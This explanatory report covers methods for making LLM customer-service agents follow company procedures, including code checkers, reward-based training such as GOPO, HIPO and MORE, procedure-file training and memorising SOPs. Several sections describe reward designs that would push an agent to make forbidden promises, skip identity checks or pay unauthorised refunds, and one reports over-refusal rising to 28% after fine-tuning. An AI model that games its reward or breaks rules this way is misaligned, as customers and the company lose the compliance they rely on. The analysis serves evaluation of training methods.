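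Code checks can also miss forbidden actions because the rules are incomplete. When Xiao and colleagues replayed their SOPBench rules over recorded conversations that contained a forbidden action, the rules caught about three-quarters of them. The researchers attribute the misses to gaps in the rules.

Sankar and colleagues proved that their checker allows a call only if the coded rules permit it, but no proof shows that those rules match what the company meant. Their system also blocks an action whenever information it needs is missing. This is sensible when money is involved, but it means that every refund stops if the service that supplies order dates goes down.

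ContrAgent offers two partial safeguards. It translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review, and it tests whether one conversation can satisfy all the rules. The test would catch the conflict between a rule that requires a transfer in every conversation and a rule that forbids transfers. It would miss the conflict between a rule that forbids step A before step B and a rule that forbids B before A, because a conversation with neither step satisfies both. A company can also run new rules in a log-only mode, as Elkoussy and Perez's system allows, and read the logged violations before it turns on blocking.

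### Fixed logic around a free conversation

Current products differ in how much they control with code and how much they leave to the model. In Observe.AI's contact-centre agents, fixed logic governs the steps, and the model converses freely within each one. With NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling LLM applications, developers script flows for the dialogue itself. Kang and colleagues point out that this gives the software access to the conversation but limits it to what the developers anticipated, which was also the weakness of old telephone menus.

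Sponsio, the open-source program from which ContrAgent grew, checks the agent's actions, not the conversation, against its rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* applies the same idea to Microsoft's coding assistant in VS Code, where the agent may not publish its changes until security scans have covered every recent edit, so an old scan doesn't count if the agent has edited the code since. A refund rule could likewise make an identity check expire when a different person joins the chat, provided that something outside the model could detect the change.

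## Training with rewards: the GOPO method

Checks in code can miss an implied promise such as "You're all set!" Training addresses this problem earlier by making the model less likely to write such a sentence. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained model's behaviour depends heavily on what the reward measures.

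In February 2026, Xu and colleagues published Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization (GOPO), a method that applies reinforcement learning to sales and service conversations. They found that SOPs in prompts had inconsistent effects, and they offer GOPO as an alternative that they say imposes hard constraints.

### One agent plans, another writes

GOPO splits the work between two language models. The Expert Agent reads the recent turns of the conversation, along with the customer's intent and emotion, and picks a sequence of skills from a human-written list. The Customer Service Agent then writes a reply based on that sequence. If a customer of the refund shop asks anxiously when her $80 will arrive, the Expert Agent might pick "reassure" and then "explain the bank's role", and the Customer Service Agent would turn these into sentences.

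The split lets the researchers train the two agents on different things. The expert learns from whole conversations, because a reply that sounds good by itself may not help the customer finish what she came to do.

### How the expert earns its reward

The training software compares the expert's sequence of skills with a teacher's sequence, which serves as the answer key. The score is a version of normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure that search engines use to judge whether the best results come first. Each skill has a value that depends on its place in the teacher's order, and the score divides that value by a number that grows with the skill's position in the prediction:

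score = (sum of value ÷ log₂(position + 1) for the prediction) ÷ (the same sum for the teacher's order)

Suppose the teacher's order is a, b, c. With relevance grades of 3, 2 and 1, the usual formula 2^grade − 1 gives values of 7, 3 and 1. The total for the teacher's order is 7/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2, or 9.39. If the expert predicts b, a, the total is 3/1 + 7/1.585, or 7.42. The expert's score is 7.42/9.39, about 0.79.

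Now let a, b and c stand for the refund shop's identity check, order check and refund:

| Predicted sequence | Score |
|---|---|
| Identity, order, refund | 1.00 |
| Identity, order | 0.95 |
| Identity, refund | 0.81 |
| Order, identity | 0.79 |
| Refund, identity, order | 0.74 |
| Order, refund | 0.39 |

The correct sequence scores highest, so training pushes the expert toward it. But the score measures resemblance to the teacher, and reflects how dangerous a mistake is only by coincidence. Paying first and checking afterwards earns 0.74, not much less than doing the two checks in the wrong order and paying nothing. A chain condition like the one SOPBench uses would give zero for paying before checking.

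### How the reply agent earns its reward

A judging model rates the Customer Service Agent's reply on several qualities, and a weighted sum of the ratings is the reward. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, also includes a term for the distance between the reply and the skill that the expert chose. In simplified form, training therefore favours replies with a high value of:

weighted sum of the judge's ratings − weight × distance from the chosen skill

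The weights shift over the turns of the conversation, so the same reply can be worth more early on than near the end.

With this formula, a high score from the judge can outweigh the penalty for distance. Suppose the expert has chosen "explain the bank's role". A reply that does this gets 7.0 from the judge and loses 0.5 for distance, which leaves 6.5. The reply "Don't worry, you'll have it by Friday" gets 8.0 and loses 1.2, which leaves 6.8, so training would make the forbidden promise more likely. A heavier penalty would reverse the result here, but someone would have to find a weight that also worked in every other conversation.

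### Results

The main measure is Task-focused Sequential Engagement (TSE), the score that rises when an agent completes the key parts of a task in few turns. Xu and colleagues derived it from real e-commerce conversations. On Mgshop, one of their shopping datasets, a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) scored as follows:

| Training of the 7B model | TSE on Mgshop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.745 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce example conversations | 0.836 |
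| PPO, a standard RL algorithm | 0.858 |
| GOPO | 0.924 |

Plain imitation alone raised the score by 0.091, more than half of the total gain. GOPO scored 0.066 higher than PPO. Across all four datasets, its lead over PPO was 7–10%.

Larger models gained a little more:

| GOPO model | Mgshop | MultiWOZ | TmallBrand-A | TmallBrand-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.924 | 0.754 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
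| Qwen3-8B | 0.938 | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.948 | 0.770 | 0.851 | 0.852 |

The 14B version scored 0.9475 on Mgshop, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.9338 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.9387. The 7B version scored below both. The 14B score is a good result for a model cheap enough for many companies to run themselves, but the lead is only about 0.01 on the researchers' own measure, and the general models had no training on this kind of conversation.

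Xu and colleagues also had a language model grade replies for coherence, completeness and emotional appropriateness. The 14B model scored highest on three datasets, though its lead on one was only 0.004 points, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on MultiWOZ.

### Taking the expert away, or lending it out

To see what the planner contributes, Xu and colleagues removed it from both the trained and the untrained 14B system. The table shows TSE.

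| System | Mgshop | TmallBrand-A |
|---|---|---|
| GOPO, both agents | 0.948 | 0.851 |
| GOPO without the expert | 0.937 | 0.802 |
| Untrained, both agents | 0.735 | 0.637 |
| Untrained, without the expert | 0.433 | 0.182 |

The researchers call the loss without the expert substantial. The TmallBrand-A results support this, with TSE falling by 5.7% and the judged reward by 13.3%, but on Mgshop TSE falls by only 1.1%. The results without training are more striking, because having one model choose a strategy before another wrote the reply raised TSE by 0.30 on one dataset and 0.46 on the other. A company could try this two-model setup with prompts alone before paying for RL.

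When the trained expert chose the strategy for large models without GOPO training, Qwen-235B gained slightly, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.9387 to 0.9453 on Mgshop, and Gemini-2.5 lost slightly. The labels in the published table leave some doubt about which model planned and which wrote. If they are read the other way round, Qwen-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5 scored 0.87, 0.79 and 0.74 under the trained expert, far below what they scored alone. On either reading, no mixed pair matched the 0.9475 of the two agents trained together, so adding the expert to a stronger model seems unlikely to help a company much.

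### Are the constraints hard?

GOPO does not impose constraints in the sense of rules that the model's output cannot break. The Customer Service Agent receives the chosen skill as input, much as it would receive an SOP in a prompt, and the penalty for departing from that skill applies only during training. In deployment, nothing blocks a violating reply from reaching the customer. For example, the agent can receive the skill "explain the bank's role" and still write "You'll have it by Friday".

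The list of skills comes closest to a hard constraint. A shop can leave "promise a date" off the list, and if the surrounding program rejects any skill that isn't on it, the expert cannot order that promise. But the other agent still writes freely, so the guarantee is weaker than the one provided by the Thai debt-collection agent's catalogue of approved sentences.

Xu and colleagues name SOP matching as part of GOPO's reward but don't define it, so readers can't tell whether it would detect a missing identity check. None of their evaluation measures counts broken rules. TSE covers progress through the task, the judged scores cover the quality of replies, and a fourth measure, BLEU, counts words shared with a reference reply. GOPO may well have made its agents more compliant, but TSE penalises a turn spent on an identity check, so the published gains could also have come with lower compliance.

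### When compliance is one reward among several

The obvious repair is to add a compliance score to the reward. Whether this works depends on how compliance and the other goals vary together in the model's own replies. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove that over a small training step, a goal improves if replies with a higher total reward also tend to score higher on that goal, and gets worse if they tend to score lower. In symbols:

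change in compliance ≈ step size × Cov(compliance, total reward)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the total is w × compliance + speed, then:

Cov(compliance, total) = w × Var(compliance) + Cov(compliance, speed)

Suppose compliance has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance with speed of −0.06, because the agent's quickest conversations are often those where it skips a check. With w = 1, the result is −0.02, so training makes the agent less compliant even though the reward includes compliance. With w = 2, the result is +0.02, and compliance improves. Compliance improves only when w is above 1.5, but the shop can't know this threshold in advance, and it shifts as the agent changes.

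Lu and Jiang trained small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, combined in ten different ways. In 19 of 30 runs, one goal fell well below its peak while others improved, and that goal was always accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B finished at 36% accuracy when trained on a plain weighted sum of the three rewards and at 54% when accuracy was the only reward. Eighteen of the 19 runs involved two versions of Qwen2.5, while Qwen3-1.7B mostly improved on all three goals under the same training. A reward formula, like a written SOP, can therefore suit one model and harm another.

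The problem also occurs in customer conversations. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained ByteDance agents to state facts such as credit limits and interest rates correctly and to sound natural. When they added the two rewards together, accuracy was lower than when they trained on the accuracy reward alone, and reply quality was lower than when they trained on the quality reward alone. Accuracy also varied more than twice as much during training.

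Their system, MORE, trains for the goals separately. At each step it first trains the model on questions about the customer's profile, such as the interest on a 10,000-yuan loan. It then freezes a copy of the model and trains the original to write better replies, penalizing it for drifting from the copy. Reply quality is measured by several rewards, and their weights change according to how strongly each one currently affects the model.

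In a 14-day live test, MORE raised sales conversions by 16.5% over a scripted system. In customer service, it raised satisfaction by 1.1% and cut transfers to human staff by 1.8% compared with a system that looked up answers in a list of common questions. These results are unusually practical, but they provide little evidence about the training method itself because MORE was compared with older kinds of system. They also don't show whether the agent followed the SOP. Fewer transfers are an improvement only if the SOP allowed the agent to keep those conversations, and a customer who takes out a loan may not have heard the required disclosures.

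Li and colleagues also report the standard MultiWOZ measures, which check whether the agent offered a suitable hotel or restaurant and supplied every detail the customer asked for. MORE fully succeeded in 84.8% of dialogues, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier system. GOPO's TSE on the same dataset isn't comparable with these figures.

### Requiring a minimum: HIPO

A different approach is to take compliance out of the bargaining until it reaches a set level. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, published in March, do this for compliance with the system prompt. They ask training to:

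maximise the average user score, subject to average compliance ≥ 0.7

A judging model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gives each reply two scores from 0 to 1. The compliance score measures how well the reply follows the system prompt, regardless of what the user wanted. The user score leaves out the system prompt and measures how well the reply serves the user's request.

Suppose one way of behaving has a compliance score of 0.5 and a user score of 0.9, and another has 0.8 and 0.5. If the two scores are added with equal weight, the first ranks higher, at 1.4 to 1.3. If compliance must be at least 0.7, the first isn't allowed, however much users like it. Once an agent is above the minimum, only the user score counts, so extra compliance makes no difference.

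HIPO enforces the minimum with a weight, λ, that adjusts itself:

new λ = max(0, old λ − 0.07 × (average compliance − 0.7))

The model writes four replies to each prompt. The software compares each reply with the other three, on the user score and the compliance score separately, then adds the user result to the compliance result multiplied by a weight, λ. If average compliance stays at 0.6, λ grows by 0.007 per step, so it would rise from its starting value of 2.0 to 2.7 over 100 steps. If compliance stays above 0.7, λ shrinks, and in the published training run it eventually reached zero. The method still adds the rewards together at every step, but it adjusts the weight during training, so a designer doesn't have to guess it.

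Chen and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of system prompts and user messages. In half of the pairs, the two conflict. In one conflicting pair, the system prompt describes a teacher who may answer only with questions, and the user message is from a pupil who asks for the eight parts of speech. The table covers the conflicting pairs from a held-out test set of 200 pairs. Each cell gives compliance, then the user score.

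| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.27 |
| SFT | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| RL on compliance only | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.21 | not tested |
| RL on user score only | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.66 | not tested |
| HIPO | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.72 |

HIPO worked as intended, raising compliance to about the 0.70 threshold and then improving the user score. Of the five models in the study, only Phi-3 ended visibly below the threshold, at 0.68. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.04 either way, so that shortfall could be due to chance, as could HIPO's lead in compliance over SFT on Qwen3-8B. The gains in user score are much too large to be due to chance.

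HIPO also avoided much of the over-refusal that imitation produced. In one test, adding a safety prompt raised the share of harmless requests refused by the SFT version of Qwen3-1.7B from 2% to 28%. The HIPO version's rate rose from 3% to 9%, about the same as the untrained model's, and it complied with fewer harmful requests than either of the other two.

### What a minimum of 0.7 permits

The judge's instructions set the typical deduction for a major violation at 0.5. If 60% of replies contained one such violation and the other 40% were perfect, average compliance would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or exactly 0.7. A refund agent could therefore meet the requirement while breaking an important rule in most of its conversations. Training also gives the agent an incentive to break rules within this limit, because the user score ignores the SOP. When a customer asks for a forbidden $900 refund,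 the agent gets a higher user score for paying her.

The judge also considers at most three requirements per reply, chosen for their importance. That limit suits a short system prompt, but the refund SOP has five rules, and real SOPs have many more.

Nor does 0.7 mean the same thing to every judge. Chen and colleagues had three other models score the compliance of the Qwen3-1.7B versions:

| Judge | Untrained | SFT | HIPO |
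|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (used in training) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Claude | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

All four judges rated HIPO above the untrained model, so the improvement is real. But only the judge used in training rated it above 0.7, and Claude rated SFT above HIPO. The researchers call the rankings generally consistent, which is fair for the comparison with the untrained model but overstates the agreement about SFT. When a program can check a rule, such as the order of tool calls, it can also supply the reward, which removes the uncertainty caused by differences between judges.

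Chen and colleagues didn't test a fixed weighted sum, so their experiment can't show that a minimum works better. The best direct comparison comes from outside dialogue. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a driving model with separate minimums of 99% for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. On a difficult set of real scenes, the model stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% under hand-tuned fixed weights, but it made less progress along the route. In mathematics, a 7B model with a minimum for correctness got 88.7% of answers right. A method that combined the same goals without minimums got 76.8% right, and its answers were half as long.

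Separate minimums would suit an SOP better than HIPO's single average, which lets a polite greeting make up for a skipped identity check. But the driving model still missed its 99% target by six points in those scenes, and by 16 points in a second, synthetic set. A minimum set in training is a target for the training cases. Even an agent that meets a 99% minimum for identity checks on live traffic could skip the check for up to 10 customers in every 1,000.

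## Training on procedures: following new ones and memorising one

A company can train its agent's model to follow whatever SOP appears in the prompt, including SOPs the model has never seen. Alternatively, it can store its own SOP in the model's weights, so that the prompt no longer has to contain it. The choice matters most when the rules change. If the refund shop shortens its deadline from 30 days to 14, it has to update the SOP given to a model that reads it from the prompt, but it may have to retrain a model that has memorised the old one.

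### One file for instructions, limits, examples and tests

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues trained their Thai debt-collection agent to read procedures, because each creditor has its own procedure and revises it. Clients also keep the calls on their own premises to protect personal data, where the hardware can hold a 9B model but not a much larger one.

Each creditor's procedure is a single machine-readable file in a format called FlowSpec. A representative file has 15 states, 7 tools, 35 rules and 57 approved sentences. Software derives the model's instructions, the limits on its tools, the training conversations and the tests from this file. These can become inconsistent when people write them separately. The tool limits specify, for example, that the agent may look up an account only once per call and only after the caller has confirmed their name, and that it must do so before stating the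 balance.

The agent speaks by calling a tool named `reply` with the numbers of one or more approved sentences. Software then fills in details, such as the balance, from its own records, so the model can't misquote them.

The researchers started from eight base procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls, such as appointment reminders. A program altered these to produce 340 variants. It renamed tools, sometimes put the identity check first, changed how often the agent may ask for payment, and removed branches. The researchers then withheld one base procedure and all its variants, leaving 297 procedures for training.

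They also renumbered and shuffled the approved sentences in every training conversation, so a model had to read the list each time and couldn't learn, for example, that sentence 12 is always the greeting.

Ordinary code played the agent in these conversations by stepping through the procedure's states. It also chose the customer's moves so that rarely visited branches came up more often. The researchers discarded conversations that broke a rule and used the remaining 2,506 for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B, which took about five hours on one H100 GPU.

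### What the training improved

The test had 43 scenarios from four procedures that were not in the training set. Three were related to procedures in the training set, and the fourth came from the withheld family. The procedure determines the right answer for some checks, such as which tool a state requires or how the agent should record the outcome of the call, while others depend on the conversation, such as whether the agent entered what the caller said. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

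| | Three procedures with relatives in training | Procedure from the withheld family |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios passed | 7 of 22 → 22 of 22 | 8 of 21 → 18 of 21 |
| Checks that depend on the procedure | 71% → 100% | 67% → 93% |
| Checks that depend on the conversation | 97% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Checks of declared rules | 95 of 96 → 96 of 96 | 125 of 126 → 126 of 126 |

The model passed 15 of the 43 scenarios before training and 40 after, including all 15 it had passed before. The untrained model already handled what callers told it. Its main errors were leaving out a required tool call or recording the wrong outcome, which it did in 21 scenarios before training and 3 after.

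The untrained model failed only 2 of 222 checks on declared rules, such as the limit on payment requests, so the higher pass rate shows that the agent completed more of the procedure, not that it broke fewer prohibitions. A program could check only 8 of the 35 rules in the representative procedure. The model reads the other 27 as prose, and it could break one and still pass.

An untrained 27B model passed 37 scenarios, only three fewer than the trained 9B model. The 27B model doesn't fit the clients' hardware at standard precision, and Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues didn't test a compressed version. A company with a larger machine might get nearly the same result without training.

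The study also has no comparison model trained on the same number of conversations from unvaried procedures, so it cannot show that variety helped. Some of the gain could come from simpler lessons, such as always recording an outcome before hanging up. The result on the withheld family is evidence of transfer, but it covers only one family, with simulated callers and text instead of speech.

### Mistakes that the tests can't find

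When the instructions, training examples and tests all come from one file, a mistake in that file ends up in all three. If someone at the refund shop typed 90 days instead of 30, an agent that refunded a 60-day-old order would still get full marks.

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues audited their own files and the material generated from them, and found 11 defects. Eight showed up in the test scores. The most serious defect affected about 1% of the generated conversations, in which the agent disclosed a balance to a caller whose identity it had not verified. Thai law prohibits that disclosure, so an agent can learn to break the law from an error in the generator.

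The other three defects did not show up in the scores. In three procedures, the agent recorded the call as a success when the caller was silent. Three procedures used data fields as scratch space. In 441 of 970 recorded calls, a customer-facing field contained internal text from the generator. A company that adopts this design still needs someone to compare the file with the law and with what the business intended, and preferably tests written from the original SOP by a different person.

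### Rewarding the right sequence of calls

Elkoussy and Perez used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They turned the AgentLTL compliance score, which weighs the rules an agent has broken, into half of the reward:

reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × e^(−distance)

The distance compares the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. Each missing, extra or wrong tool adds 1, and the right tool with the wrong values adds 0.5. Suppose an agent skips one call, has a compliance score of 0.8 and gives a wrong answer in the correct format, which is worth 0.1. Its reward is about 0.52, made up of 0.4 for compliance, 0.025 for the answer and 0.092 for the tool calls. Partial credit helps a small model that rarely completes a whole procedure, because training can still distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. Unlike GOPO's reward, this one also includes an explicit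 count of broken rules, which code calculates without a judging model.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B on 300 short procedures, each with three to seven tool calls.

| Test | Correct answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Two patterns left out of training (39 tasks) | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

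Accuracy rose by 38.5 points and compliance by 17.5 on the two patterns left out of training, a loop and a choice between branches. The gain with new tool names suggests that the model had learned more than a fixed list of names. It also stopped repeating steps without making progress, and averaged 9 tool calls per task on the full benchmark instead of 50.

The procedures were artificial, like those in the blocking experiment. Even after training, the model never solved the tasks that combined nested loops with branches. A compliance score of 0.8 means that the agent broke rules carrying a fifth of the total weight, which would be far too much for identity checks. The main results compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so they can't show how much the compliance part of the reward contributed.

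Training on a runtime checker's verdicts can also transfer to new rules. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) reduced the share of runs with violations from 34.8% to 16.7% on tasks whose rules were not in the training data, and kept the checker in place to block the remaining violations.

### Rules that change during the conversation

A model that has learned to obey rules more reliably may keep obeying a rule after someone withdraws it. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, studied this with formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, that a simulated user added, changed and withdrew over four to eight turns. They count a reply as a relapse if it still follows a withdrawn rule, and include only rules that a reply would seldom satisfy by chance.

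Their method first uses SFT to teach the model to list the rules in force and reply accordingly. The model then practises on new conversations, and the software keeps only the turns in which both the list and the reply are correct. A final preference stage pairs two of the model's own replies to the same message. In most pairs, one reply follows a withdrawn rule and the other is correct, and training makes the correct reply more likely than the incorrect one.

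The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that included types of rule it had not seen in training. A conversation succeeds only if every reply follows all the current rules and none of the withdrawn ones.

| Version | Relapse | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| After SFT and practice | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After the preference stage | 9.4% | 37.0% |
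| Untrained, with software listing the current rules | 14.8% | 39.0% |

SFT and practice nearly doubled relapse, although the model could identify which rules applied. On familiar types of rule, it listed the applicable rules completely correctly in 92% of turns, but then often failed to follow them. Varshney and Yadav explain that discarding bad examples leaves the model with no examples of what to avoid. The preference stage supplied these and took only 17 minutes.

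The training lowered the model's score on IFEval, a general test of instruction-following, from 72.5% to 66.0%. Without any training, software that listed only the current rules in each prompt produced about as many successful conversations, though with more relapse. When the software also listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 38.0%.

Company procedures differ from formatting rules, and larger models may revert to an old rule less often. Still, if the shop changes its deadline, deleting "30 days" from the SOP would be safer than adding a note that the 30-day rule no longer applies.

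### Storing the SOP in the weights

Long SOPs make every conversation more expensive because the model has to process the full text again for each customer. According to Liu and colleagues, who built the CC-Gen generator of nested rules, the rules that companies put in prompts can already reach about 50,000 tokens (each roughly a short word), far more than a customer's message.

Their method, CAP-CPT (Category-Aware Policy Continued Pretraining), replaces the document with a short identifier such as "#P12301". In a working system, other software would choose the identifier that fits the customer's request, and the model would have to recall the rules it stands for.

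An LLM first sorts the document's rules by type, because the model has to learn different things from each. It then writes training data to match. In the refund shop, the result might look like this:

| Type of rule | Example | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Payment timing depends on the customer's bank | Paraphrases, with questions and answers |
| Behavioural | Never promise a payment date | The same, plus 1,000 situations with exemplary replies |
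| Conditional | Refuse a refund on an order more than 30 days old | The same questions and answers for every branch, plus 5,000 simulated cases |

The method also separates simple conditions from complex ones, such as a return deadline that depends on the customer's membership level. A simulated case might describe a silver member who wants to return shoes after 100 days, then apply the rules step by step to reach the answer. These cases make up most of the data, and a document with 25 conditional rules can need 125,000 of them.

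The model then learns, through continued pretraining, to predict every token of this material, including the questions, much as it first learned from general text. Finally, it goes through SFT on complete worked examples of tasks, with the identifier in place of the document.

Liu and colleagues compared this with SFT alone on CC-Gen tasks with five arguments each. The last two columns give the share of tasks completed with 1,000 and 30,000 worked examples, respectively.

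| Model and depth of rules | Untrained, document in prompt | SFT alone | CAP-CPT, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 1 | 7% | 4% → 98% | 57% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 3 | 1% | 0% → 52% | 36% → 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 1 | 82% | 3% → 78% | 44% → 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 3 | 53% | 1% → 36% | 16% → 47% |

CAP-CPT helped most when worked examples were scarce or the rules were deeply nested. It turned Qwen2.5-32B, which could hardly use the document, into a competent agent. Qwen3-32B, which reads such documents much better, did slightly worse after memorising the document than when given it to read. Liu and colleagues suspect that training on hand-written solutions overwrites some of a strong model's ability. When they trained Qwen3-32B on solutions it had written itself, it reached 58% on what appear to be the same depth-3 tasks, compared with 53% when it read the document.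 Each figure comes from a single run.

For a model that already reads well, the main benefit is therefore a shorter prompt. On these artificial documents, the prompt shrank by up to 97.3%, which would cut 10,000 tokens to 270. The refund shop's five rules would fit in a short paragraph, so memorising them would save almost nothing.

The saving was 34.8% on a version of *τ-bench* in which the customer states the whole request at once. Qwen3-32B completed 28.7% of the retail tasks from memory and 27.0% with the rules in its prompt, a difference of two tasks out of 115. SFT alone reduced its score to 23.5%.

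The automatic sorting also needs checking. On the *τ-bench* rules, it found all the complex conditions but only 55% of the behavioural rules, which include getting an explicit yes before changing a booking. A missed rule gets no tailored training data, and the model can't look it up once the document is removed from the prompt.

A model can memorise rules well enough to apply them without being able to explain them. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B questions about the depth-3 document and had an LLM grade the answers out of 100. The model scored 76 with the document in its prompt. After CAP-CPT, it scored 59 with 1,000 worked examples and 13 with 30,000, although it completed many more tasks with 30,000. An agent trained this way might correctly refuse a late refund and then tell the customer the wrong deadline.

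### Changing a rule that the model has memorised

The easiest way to update a memorised SOP would be to put the change in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B with depth-3 rules, using either an override, where the prompt gives the identifier and describes what has changed, or a substitution, where it contains a complete new document instead.

| Test | CAP-CPT, 1,000 worked examples | CAP-CPT, 30,000 worked examples | Untrained, rules in prompt |
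|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 9% | 25% | 53% |
| Substitution | 7% | 5% | 53% |

The substitution result is more worrying because the prompt contained everything the model needed. An untrained copy could use such a document about half the time, so training on one set of rules had badly damaged the model's ability to use another. With SFT alone, the model almost never succeeded on either test.

Reinforcement learning may reduce the problem. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught a 7B model rules for tasks that involve images. They also began with continued pretraining and SFT. In a third stage, the model attempted each task both with and without the rules in its prompt, and used both sets of attempts to learn to follow the rules without seeing them.

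On their tool-using test, this model scored 81.1% under the memorised rules and 63.0% when the prompt changed some of them. A model trained with SFT alone scored 54.5% and 38.7%. Both models lost a similar number of points, but the one with reinforcement learning still scored much higher. On a separate test with image-based decision trees, its score fell only slightly, from 84.7% to 82.7%.

Keeping the full SOP in the prompt as well, as a precaution, could make the model perform worse. When Wang and colleagues put the unchanged rules back into the prompt, the same model's score on the tool-using test fell from 81.1% to 66.8%. Much of its loss after a rule change may therefore come from the unfamiliar kind of prompt. These results can't be compared directly with those for CAP-CPT because they come from a different benchmark.

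### What a new refund deadline would require

For the shop's change from 30 days to 14, the work would differ as follows:

| Approach | What the shop changes | New training | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, SOP in the prompt | The SOP | None | Whether the model follows the new text |
| Model trained to follow varied procedures | The procedure file, which regenerates the instructions, tool limits and tests | None intended | Whether the model clings to an earlier version |
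| Model that has memorised the SOP | The SOP and every training example that uses the old deadline | Probably needed | Whether the old rule survives, and whether other rules suffer |

If the refund function also checks the deadline in code, the shop has to update that too, whichever approach it uses.

Nobody has yet shown that the FlowSpec design avoids retraining in practice. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues tested procedures that the model had never seen, but not a new version of one it had trained on. Following a new version could be harder, as the relapses in StateWise suggest. Training on many variants should help, because the model sees the same kind of rule with different limits. A company could test this by changing one number in a procedure the model was trained on.

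If the model has memorised the SOP, adding the 14-day rule would take about 5,000 new simulated cases under Liu and colleagues' recipe, plus new paraphrases and questions. The shop would have to remove old worked examples that approve a refund on day 20, then retest the whole SOP, since training on one rule can disturb the model's handling of others. It could give the new version its own identifier and keep the old one for orders placed before the change. In a small test, Qwen3-32B stored four documents at once with almost no loss, but that test didn't include two nearly identical versions of the same SOP.

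Researchers are developing faster ways to update the weights. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a network that reads a document of up to 4,096 tokens and produces a small set of extra weights for a 284B model, with no new training run. With these weights, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents when given the actual preceding text. About one token in seven was wrong, and in a refund SOP the wrong token could be a number such as "14". The test also measured only recitation, not whether the model follows rules.

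Companies can also divide their rules by how often they change. *How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?* (2026) describes how Ant International, a payments company, does this for its merchant service agent. It teaches the model stable financial principles through continued pretraining and SOPs through SFT, but keeps data such as exchange rates in the prompt because frequent retraining would cost too much. In live tests, the agent resolved 83.3% of inquiries without human staff, up from 64.3%, and its response time fell from 18.7 seconds to 8 seconds.

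Those gains are over an older system that passed each inquiry through a series of separate modules, so they don't show that memorising the SOPs worked better than prompting the same model with them. The resolution rate also doesn't measure compliance. But the division is sensible, and the shop could apply it more strictly than Ant does. It could train the agent to verify identity before every refund, a rule that is unlikely to change, and keep the deadline and the $200 limit in the prompt and in code.
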